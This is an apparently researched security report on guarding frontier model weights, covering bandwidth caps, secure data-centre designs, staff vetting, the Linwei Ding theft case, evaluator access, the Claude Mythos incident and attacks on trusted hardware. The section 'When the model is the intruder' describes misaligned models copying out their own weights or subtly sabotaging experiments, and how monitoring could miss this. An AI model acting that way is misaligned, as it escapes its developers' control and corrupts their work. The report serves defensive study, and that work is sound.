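The bandwidth cap suits a research laboratory much better than a public chatbot, because a company serving 600,000 people at once would need a link fast enough for the whole model to be copied out in an afternoon.

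Thiergart and colleagues don't recommend a number, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. The assumed attacker has several years and may go unnoticed throughout. A limit of 1 megabit per second therefore looks too high for SL5 on its own, but it would still be useful alongside monitoring. A thief using the whole link would need three months and be conspicuous throughout, while one who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need 25 years.

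The cap works even when nobody detects the theft, but how well it protects the model depends on the assumptions behind the arithmetic. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way of shrinking a model that somewhat reduces its quality, halves the copying time. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief inside all ten could also take a different tenth from each and finish in about nine days. A custodian should therefore set one limit for all copies together.

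The method also requires the model to be much larger than the answers it needs to send, and the draft calls for other controls where that isn't true. To save capacity, the draft suggests summarising results inside the enclave or sending only the answer, without the model's written reasoning. The protected model could also send out a plan for an experiment for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

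#### What gets round the cap

The cap applies to cables, but a pocket-sized drive can hold 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. The draft requires any transfer too large for the cap to leave the enclave on encrypted physical media. A thief who takes one of these drives also needs the key, so the defence depends on how the custodian stores its keys and on the people who handle them.

Training systems regularly save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. Checkpoints add to the number of files worth stealing because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, each one is also a portable copy of the model. The foundation also points out that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints. It recommends treating the places that store them as highly privileged systems, which seems a minimum precaution for a custodian.

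The cap does not stop the theft of small secrets, because a training technique written in a thousand characters would cross even the slowest link in the table in less than a second. RAND treats the theft of such insights as a separate problem, with its own five security levels and 44 attack vectors.

The cap also allows distillation. At 10 kilobits per second, an enclave could send out about 39 gigabytes in a year, or roughly 10 billion tokens of text, which would be a substantial set of examples for training a rival model. In the SL5 design, the model's outputs stay on the air-gapped network, so an attacker would have to smuggle them out. The draft lists outputs among the assets to protect.

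### RAND's narrower design

RAND's August 2026 design is for a secure inference data centre, which runs finished models and does no training. The builders can therefore fix the software in advance and remove any feature the facility doesn't need.

The design divides the facility into separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. It also uses data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back.

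Diodes alone can't protect the weights, because a useful model has to receive questions and return answers, and a diode on the outgoing path would carry stolen weights as readily as answers. RAND therefore adds formally verified protocols for communication between the parts. Formal verification proves mathematically that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. These proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is a good reason to leave features out.

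However, a proof covers only what its specification states. If engineers prove that a gateway passes only correctly formatted answers, one of those answers could still conceal a fragment of the weights. The proof also doesn't stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a drive, and RAND recommends restricting physical access as well.

RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The evidence so far therefore concerns the separate techniques rather than a complete working site.

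Comer, of RAND, and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions in a March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre has to perform, and aggressively cut the unnecessary ones. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and restricted physical inputs. It runs intermittently and tolerates delays, so a user couldn't expect an immediate reply.

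Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". The SL5 draft takes more or less that approach, keeping a working laboratory and building defences around it. Their criticism is persuasive for a finished model with a narrow job, where every unneeded feature adds risk. But a developer can't build its next model on software that nobody may change. It could train in an SL5 laboratory and run the finished model in a facility like RAND's, though it would then have to protect the copy in transit.

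RAND's design makes a model less generally useful. With little connectivity, the model can't freely search the web or operate a customer's software, which are among the main things businesses now want from AI agents. Customers doing the security and emergency work for which RAND recommends the design may accept these limits in return for stronger protection.

### Gaps in the existing standards

Few custodians will build either design soon, and most will rely on general security standards for now. The Foundation for American Innovation examined NIST's main frameworks, the international standard ISO 27001, the SOC 2 scheme for auditing service companies and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It concluded that they work well in the environments they were designed for, which do not include AI training.

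Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, agree that the field lacks established standards. Their paper, a NIST draft (SP 800-239) open for comment until 25 September 2026, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The claim that standards are missing may now be slightly too strong, since Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI has published requirements for the computing platforms that host AI.

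Conventional defences inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but in AI training most of the traffic runs between chips inside the building. The foundation found that the volume of this traffic can make ordinary monitoring infeasible. The SL5 draft proposes encrypting traffic between chips in an enclave and capping the traffic that leaves it. Encryption protects the traffic from anyone tapping the wires, but it doesn't help staff recognise an attacker who is already using an authorised chip.

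Another weak point is the management network. Each server contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that works independently of the main operating system and lets administrators remotely restart the machine or replace its firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who controls it may be able to plant code that survives a complete reinstallation, and the foundation notes that a compromise here can spread across a whole cluster. An air gap makes it harder to get in, but an attacker could still enter through a technician's infected laptop. The foundation recommends isolating the management network and guarding it as strictly as the most privileged systems in the building.

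The foundation's review covers only training centres with a single owner and a single tenant, so it is less useful to a developer that shares a host's machines. Guo and Tomlinson do consider sharing, and describe a three-way problem of trust in which users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either of them. A chip might also expose one customer's leftover data to another if the operator hasn't properly cleared its memory. Chips that keep data sealed from the operator address part of this problem.

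To guard against distillation, Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and answers, and screening prompts before they reach the model. They also mention that some high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways. The NIST draft therefore includes the basic idea behind the SL5 cap, but it doesn't require a cap or suggest a speed.

By design, the NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. A host could adopt every recommendation in the draft and still have a poorly guarded building. In July, NIST (2026) held a workshop whose agenda included talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI unit. These efforts may eventually form a common standard, but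 a customer can't yet ask a host for a certificate that covers them all.

### What the protection costs

The SL5 rules would slow everyday research. A scientist who wants to examine a model's internal workings needs direct access to the weights, so her code must pass testing and be signed before she can run it. If she then wants to try another measurement, she may have to repeat the process. Colleagues outside the enclave can work faster, but only with the model's answers or with less sensitive models.

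Guo and Tomlinson say that large AI data centres have hardware failures every day, and sometimes every hour. In a Red Zone, a routine repair by an outside engineer requires an escort with the highest vetting and a log of everything the engineer does. A site with very few people, as Comer and Young propose, would probably need spare machines to take over until the broken ones are repaired.

The largest cost may fall on training across several sites. Developers split training this way because one site can run short of power, cooling or space. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in nearly real time. The machines have to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights from each round of training.

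For the trillion-parameter model above, a full set of gradients at one byte each is another terabyte. Sending it over a link capped at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days. A courier who delivered it on an encrypted drive once a day would average about 93 megabits per second. But the sites would then exchange updates only once a day, whereas conventional training exchanges them after every step, often within seconds.

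Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchange by physical media might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. They acknowledge that distributed training might be infeasible under their rules. If so, a developer would have to fit each training run into one facility, and the electricity available there would limit the size of the model. A competitor with weaker security could use several sites and train faster. This is probably the strongest commercial reason for a company to delay adopting SL5.

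Some of the best equipment is available only through the government, so money can't solve every difficulty. The draft notes that government bodies and their contractors can buy encryption devices certified to a higher standard than the draft requires of private companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Government support would make the equipment easier to obtain, but someone would still have to find a way to train across sites that can exchange so little data.

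### When the model is the intruder

Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insiders. These models pursue aims their developer didn't intend, and might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for this threat and relies on the overlap with defences against foreign states. Later versions will probably address it more directly.

The overlap is considerable for theft. The cap slows a model sending out its own weights just as it slows a human spy, and a model can't run a new program inside the enclave unless the program has a valid signature. Sabotage is harder to prevent, because a model can do it through its authorised work. In the draft's main scenario, AI models write and run experiments on the wider SL5 network. Inserting a subtle error in one of those experiments would take very little bandwidth, and the code might never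 do anything its permissions forbid.

One measure against theft could make such a model harder to supervise. If the enclave removes the model's written reasoning to save bandwidth, people outside lose a record they might use to spot a harmful plan. A custodian could keep the reasoning and monitor it inside the enclave, but only with software approved in advance. Guo and Tomlinson, who also regard AI agents as insiders, recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions such as deploying a new model. That would stop some mistakes, but not flaws the reviewer misses.

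Under the draft, the ICD 705 rules that a building must meet depend on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and models acting on their own. If a company designs a building to protect only against theft and later has a model it doesn't fully trust, adding the extra protection may take years.

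## Staff, contractors and outside users with access

Some people still need access to a shielded building and a capped network, and measures that keep strangers out do much less against someone with authorized access. The custodian has to decide whom to trust and how much damage any one trusted person could do alone.

### Five sensitivity levels for staff

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want a company to assign every position one of five "Sensitivity Levels", from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of the weights, and to review the levels every year. These are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, which rate a site's defences. A separate framework document defines the Sensitivity Levels in detail.

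Everyone fills in a disclosure form called a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86, which the US government gives to people who need a security clearance, is a long questionnaire about such things as past addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. The private version is similarly thorough, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private firm may lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the employee and their references.

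| Level | Duties in the access agreement | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Keep secrets and accept monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; a new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Disclosure form, closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge that some actions need two people | Adds interviews |
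| SenL-5 | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept limits on later jobs | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems, a new screening every 13 months |

A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from the monitoring triggers a new screening immediately. The draft calls for security, legal and human-resources staff to work together on insider threats. According to NIST's commentary, which the draft reprints, human resources belongs in the group because some insiders are openly disgruntled or in conflict with colleagues before they commit a crime, and network logs would not show that.

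The limits on later jobs may be hard to enforce in California, where several leading developers are headquartered. State law voids most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, although former employees must still keep trade secrets confidential.

Entering a Red Zone without an escort requires SenL-5, so even a researcher at SenL-4 needs an escort. The draft's two-person rule covers commands as well as rooms. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one at SenL-5. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

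How much the two-person rule helps depends on how many people have access. Suppose that one in 200 vetted employees would help a thief (an invented figure). If 20 people have access, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them would help, but only a 0.4% chance that at least two would. If 200 people have access, the chances rise to 63% and 26%. This supports the experts in RAND's 2024 study who wanted to keep the number in the low tens. The calculation assumes that each employee's willingness to help is independent of the others', but a foreign agency that had recruited one employee would presumably look for a second.

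### What a private employer can't check

Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. They concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it can ever be good enough for SL5. They write that companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Much of the gap between private vetting and a government clearance comes from US law.

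Government investigators can see records that an employer can't. Section 9101 of Title 5 of the US Code requires courts and police agencies to give criminal history records to the federal agencies that decide on clearances. Those agencies can also search government intelligence files, which might link an applicant's business partner to a foreign spy service. An AI company typically hires a background-check firm, which works mainly from court records, credit files and calls to former employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the company to get the applicant's written permission first.

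Congress has given some private companies more help than this. The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear power plant operators to fingerprint anyone who will have unescorted access, and the FBI compares the prints with its criminal records. The draft's "new statutory authority" could be a similar law for AI developers, though it would still not give them access to intelligence files.

Lie-detector tests are mostly unavailable too. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a test, and from punishing an employee who refuses one. An employer may ask for a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them and explains why in writing. This exception can't be used for screening, because it applies only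 after a loss. The Act doesn't bind government employers, and it lets the federal government test some contractors' staff in defence and intelligence work.

This restriction may disadvantage a private custodian less than it seems to. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs and concluded that they were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Polygraphs may still deter some people or prompt confessions, but they can flag innocent employees and miss trained spies.

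A company worried about Chinese espionage faces legal limits on keeping people of Chinese origin away from its weights. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act separately restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing, and it protects refugees and many permanent residents as well as citizens. Both laws allow exceptions for national security requirements that the government imposes, for example through a statute or an executive order, but not for an employer's own assessment of the risk.

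The company can still ask all its custodians about foreign contacts, second jobs and financial interests, and act on what a person has done. Avoiding a rule based on ancestry also makes sense for security, because such a rule would exclude many honest researchers and a foreign agency could get round it by recruiting someone it doesn't cover.

A company can't get security clearances for its custodians on its own initiative either. Under the federal rule for contractors that handle classified information (part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations), the company needs its own clearance before its employees can get theirs. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it, based on a genuine need for access to classified information. The company may then request clearances only for staff who need them, and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees.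 Only US citizens can get clearances, though a few foreigners can get a limited form of access.

Commercial model weights generally aren't classified, so guarding them doesn't create the need for access to classified information that the rule requires. A developer with military contracts can get some staff cleared for that work and might then choose them as custodians of its other models. But it couldn't clear a whole team that way, and it would have to leave out most of its foreign researchers.

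Rescreening every 13 months can also seem much stricter than the government's own practice if continuous vetting is left out of the comparison. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the US agency that vets contractors' staff, ended periodic reinvestigations for cleared contractor employees and asks them to update their questionnaire every five years. The agency combines the questionnaire with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of government and commercial records flag events such as an arrest soon after they happen. A private employer that can't search the same records has to ask its questions more often.

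The unofficial June copy of the SL5 text puts more weight on government help than the March draft did. Under the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a company can meet the requirement either by partnering with the government and using official investigations, which provide the strongest assurance according to the text, or by using the SenL system on its own. *Personnel Screening* describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research, so a custodian can't yet adopt either route as a finished procedure.

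### The theft by Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, the engineer Thiergart uses as an example of an insider, committed what is probably the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems behind its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023.

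The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This information would help someone build a computer for training large models. None of the charges concerned model weights.

The copying did not require much technical skill. The March 2024 indictment alleges that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. In December 2023 Google questioned him about a different upload, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any company material he had. That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. An insider's signed statement, like a host's certificate of deletion, evidently does not prove that the material is gone.

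Around June 2022, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his ties to either company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's identity card several times while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

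A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The most suggestive evidence was Ding's application to a Chinese state programme for attracting talent, but he applied in late 2023, months after he had taken the documents.

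On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release for trade-secret crimes. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

The sentence was longer than the guidelines suggested, though it may look light given the ten-year maximum on each trade-secret count. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "brazen" theft. Federal guidelines tie sentences for this kind of crime largely to financial loss, which was hard to prove because Google still had its documents and supercomputers. A thief who copied a model's weights might benefit from the same difficulty.

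The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing his conviction.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denies investing in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions can make it harder to build a business on stolen knowledge, though these came more than three years after Ding copied the files.

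Better vetting when Google hired him would probably not have stopped him. He began copying about three years later, and nothing in the case suggests he joined with a plan to steal. A government clearance might not have revealed much either, given the judge's finding about his intentions at the time. The SL5 draft's rules on second jobs and foreign contacts cover what he was doing, but they depend on the employee to report it, and he hid it from Google.

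Technical and physical controls look more useful here. An air-gapped network has no route to a personal cloud account, so Ding would have needed another way to get the files out. Requiring a second proof of identity at the entrance would have made it harder for an intern to use Ding's card. With both controls in place, he would still have remembered what he had learned at Google.

### What each tier of outside access exposes

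People outside the company also need access, sometimes extensive. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test whether a model has dangerous abilities or deceives its users, and their findings are more useful if the developer can't choose what they see. But each additional kind of access creates another way the model could be stolen or leaked.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to establish a common basis for addressing this conflict. They developed the RUSI matrix through three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual specialists, involving 39 experts in all. They use the three tiers of access that are usual in the testing industry.

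With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions to the model and sees only the answers, while the weights stay with the developer. An evaluator, or someone using the evaluator's login, could still misuse the model's abilities, look for prompts that defeat its safeguards, or collect answers to train a rival model. The danger is greater before release, when evaluators may be testing a version whose safeguards aren't yet in place.

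Grey-box access also gives an evaluator a limited view inside the model. The evaluator might see logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token, or activations, the numbers passing between its layers. These help testers work out why a model gave an answer, but they can also help someone steal the model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used partial information about logits, available through an ordinary commercial interface, to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer contains only a small part of a model's weights, far less than a working copy would need.

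White-box access covers the model's weights, architecture, training data and development records. It allows the most thorough tests, including retraining the model to see what it can do without its safeguards. If the developer sends the evaluator a copy of the model, the evaluator becomes another custodian. The developer can avoid that by having the evaluator work on the developer's machines, but under the SL5 draft the evaluator would then face the same slow code checks as the developer's own researchers.

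The matrix itself is finer than these three tiers. It separates six types of access, including access to training data, to evaluation data and to the computers used for testing, and gives each an indicative severity rating for seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
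- access that persists when it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues say these failures could lead to a model being used as a weapon. They match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual measures, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should carry out each one. The principles are familiar from ordinary computer security. People should get the least access their task requires, for a limited time, and the developer should plan as if somebody has already broken in.

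The division of responsibility is probably the most useful part for a custodian. A developer can set an expiry date on a login, but only the evaluator knows that an employee has left or shared a password. The login may keep working unless someone has agreed to tell the developer.

Google supported work on the framework financially, and as a developer it has an interest in how much outsiders can see, although developers, evaluators and academics all took part. The framework covers closed models tested by private evaluators and independent researchers, and leaves out government regulators and law enforcement. Its severity ratings are based on expert judgement rather than measured frequencies, which is reasonable when so few incidents are public.

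### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised people were using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had limited access to selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences under a programme called Project Glasswing. The unauthorised users apparently got in through an outside vendor's environment.

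TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond that environment. It didn't confirm who the users were, how they got in or what they did.

The remaining details come from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The users reportedly belonged to a group interested in unreleased AI models, and one person connected with them had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of a contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named and arranged earlier models.

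Some of the information behind that guess reportedly came from a breach at another company, Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM. If this is right, the compromise of LiteLLM helped unauthorized users reach one of the most closely restricted models in the world, by way of two other companies. A developer can extend its security duties to its vendors by contract, but to prevent this, it would also have had to notice that the Mercor breach made its own addresses easier to guess.

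The published accounts differ on the contractor's role. TechRadar describes a group that used one person's expertise and permissions, while Tom's Hardware describes a worker who used the access to reach Mythos and then opened it to colleagues. In both versions, someone with a legitimate reason to use Anthropic's systems was central to the breach. Staff vetting might not have raised concerns about such a person, since the group seems to have been motivated by curiosity.

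It isn't clear how long the access lasted. Bloomberg described regular use that was still going on when it published, and TechRadar adds that the group had previously gained access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware dates the first or last use. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found, so Bloomberg's account remains the main evidence for most of the details.

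The group reportedly kept to harmless jobs, such as making simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. Software that looks for dangerous requests would be likely to miss this kind of use, so a developer also has to watch who is using the model. It could give each evaluator a personal login that works only for the model under test and only from approved machines. A guessed address would then be useless by itself, and a shared login would be easier to spot.

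In the incident, people used Mythos without permission, but there are no reports that anyone stole its weights. In the RUSI framework's terms, the users had something like black-box access, and Anthropic could shut them out by withdrawing credentials or moving the model.

The users would keep any answers they had already received. That hardly matters for websites, but Mozilla said that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser. A different group with the same access could have collected a similar list within its first days, and would still have had it after losing the login.

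## Running a model on hardware whose operator is not trusted

A developer can vet its own staff and limit each evaluator's access, but it has little say over the technicians in a host's data centre. Those technicians control the machine, and an ordinary machine has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model. Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a computer calculate with the encrypted weights directly, but it is still far too slow for large models. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere on the host's premises.

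Confidential computing keeps the readable copy of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that the host's administrators can't look into. The hardware stops even the machine's own operating system from reading the TEE's memory, and it turns off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. It can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of the device's identity and the software it is running.

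*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, sets out a design for running a finished model on hardware whose operator is not trusted. The design treats the model's owner, its user and the host as possible attackers of one another. It also assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host's network and storage.

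### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer starts by encrypting the weights on its own systems. It commonly uses one key for the file and a second key to encrypt the first, so it can guard a small key closely and keep the large file in ordinary cloud storage. The developer still has to trust its own staff and systems, because training on ordinary machines leaves at least one unencrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying that copy once the encrypted version is in place. A thief could also take the encrypted file and keep it for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

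The program that loads the model inside the TEE handles the decrypted weights, so a flaw in it could leak them. The program contains no secrets, so the developer, the host and the customer can all read its source code. They also need to know that nobody tampered with the program during compilation. One solution is for each party to compile it separately and check that the results match exactly. Even then, they all depend on the same outside libraries and tools.

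The host starts this program in a TEE on its own machine. As the machine boots, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each layer of software. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters that layer. The hardware then signs the fingerprints with a private key to produce the attestation. Anyone relying on the attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware and protects the signing keys. With Amazon's Nitro system, that company is also the host, so a developer still has to trust Amazon as a firm, though far fewer of its employees. Amazon promises in its service terms that its operators have no access to customers' data on Nitro, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, has reviewed that claim.

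The attestation goes to a key service, which holds the decryption key for the weights and a policy listing the programs allowed to receive it. The service checks the attestation's signature and compares the fingerprints with the policy. If both checks pass, it encrypts the weights' key with a temporary public key that the TEE included in its attestation. The host relays the encrypted key to the TEE but can't decrypt it.

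This step requires trust in everyone who can edit the policy. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service with Amazon. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can add himself to the policy and have the service decrypt the weights, without attacking a TEE.

The program uses the key to decrypt the weights inside the TEE, then loads them onto the AI chips that do most of the computation. Some of these chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode and can receive the weights in encrypted form. Engineers can attach a chip that lacks this mode to a TEE on the machine's main processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the processor and the chip, and the designers acknowledge that this arrangement is "not airtight". The developer now depends on the makers of both the processor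 and the AI chip. A large model also runs on many chips, and the design doesn't cover the security of the links between them.

While the model runs, the host's software relays questions and answers through a narrow channel. The host can delay that traffic or switch the machine off at any time. The trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the weights secret, but the developer still has to trust the host to keep the service running.

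The developer can withdraw the model by removing the program from the key service's policy, so that the next request for the key fails. It must also remove every retired version of the program, because an attacker could otherwise run an old version and exploit a known flaw in it to reach the weights. For especially risky models, the developer can keep the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights.

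None of this affects a machine that already has the key in its memory. The developer has to rely on the host to shut that machine down, unless the program regularly checks for renewed permission and erases the weights if it gets none. The host couldn't secretly remove this check, because that would change the program's fingerprint and the attestation would no longer match. The check would need a clock that the host can't stop.

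### Where to put the key service

How much the host can do depends heavily on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Who might still get the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host's cloud, in the developer's account | Easiest to set up, and may already support attestation checks | The host, or anyone who takes over the account |
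| A machine the developer controls | The host can't edit the policy | Anyone who breaks into that machine or finds a mistake in how it checks attestations |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Anyone who defeats the TEE |

Running the key service in the host's cloud removes much of the protection against the host, which can physically reach the equipment and might bypass the service's policy. It still helps against a junior technician or an outside hacker. A separate machine is better if the developer distrusts the host as a company, but the developer must then build and secure a key service itself, which is difficult.

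RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to run inside the TEE. This removes the separate machine as a target but puts the key in the host's building, where its safety depends entirely on the hardware. RAND therefore asks that the TEE include protection against physical attack and run only code audited and signed in advance.

Microsoft is already working with OpenAI on such systems, and Amazon with Anthropic, according to *AI Security Priorities*. The paper says there is still a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Managing keys for thousands of machines is complicated, and organisations lack good measurements of how much the protection slows different models.

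### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

A developer whose customers use Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware has to check several kinds of attestation. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, reported that the industry had no common standard for this. In September OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding when a machine may decrypt a model.

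*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds that stay within one country's legal borders. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said its purpose is to protect "the model from the customer", whereas most confidential computing for AI protects the customer's data.

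The developer first signs a set of conditions that the customer's machine must meet. To get the model's key, the machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. The machine's reply must tie the challenge to the fingerprint of the running program and to a temporary key for delivering the model's key. The developer can require this evidence from the AI chip as well as the main processor. The broker then checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them, and whether the reply is fresh. If anything fails to match, the broker withholds the model's key. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

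This is close to the exchange in the earlier design. Its main contribution is a written format that many companies could share, with software for using it and a public test suite. A shared format would make it easier for a developer to place its model with several hosts under the same rules, and for an auditor to check those rules.

The evidence that it works on real hardware comes from OPAQUE itself, which says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks also rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. As Pogorelec explains, passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, and a developer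 would need a separate test on the actual machine.

That is reasonable for a developer preview, but it doesn't justify handing over a valuable key. A more lasting problem is that the broker can't distinguish a signature made by genuine hardware from one made with a key an attacker extracted from that hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

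The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, says the technology aims to make it uneconomic or illogical for a machine's owner to read the contents of a TEE, but doesn't promise to make it impossible. This matters for a frontier model, which is valuable enough to justify an expensive attack.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the memory of protected servers. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. The researchers tested the main TEE technologies for server processors, which are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

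| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the older type |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory; indirectly, Nvidia's protected mode |

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the products' threat model, the set of attacks the products are designed to resist. AMD said it had no plans to issue a fix. That position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it is much less reassuring for an AI developer that uses a TEE because it doesn't trust the data center's owner.

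The equipment prices don't cover everything an outsider would need, which includes getting into the data centre and controlling the machine's software. The host's staff may already have both kinds of access. A customer running a model on its own premises certainly does, and the Weight Custody Manifest is meant for that situation.

WireTap and TEE.fail are especially damaging because they recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE, and a key service that accepts the forged attestation will send that computer the key that decrypts the weights. TEE.fail used keys from the main processor to undermine Nvidia's protected mode in this way, without breaking into the Nvidia chip itself.

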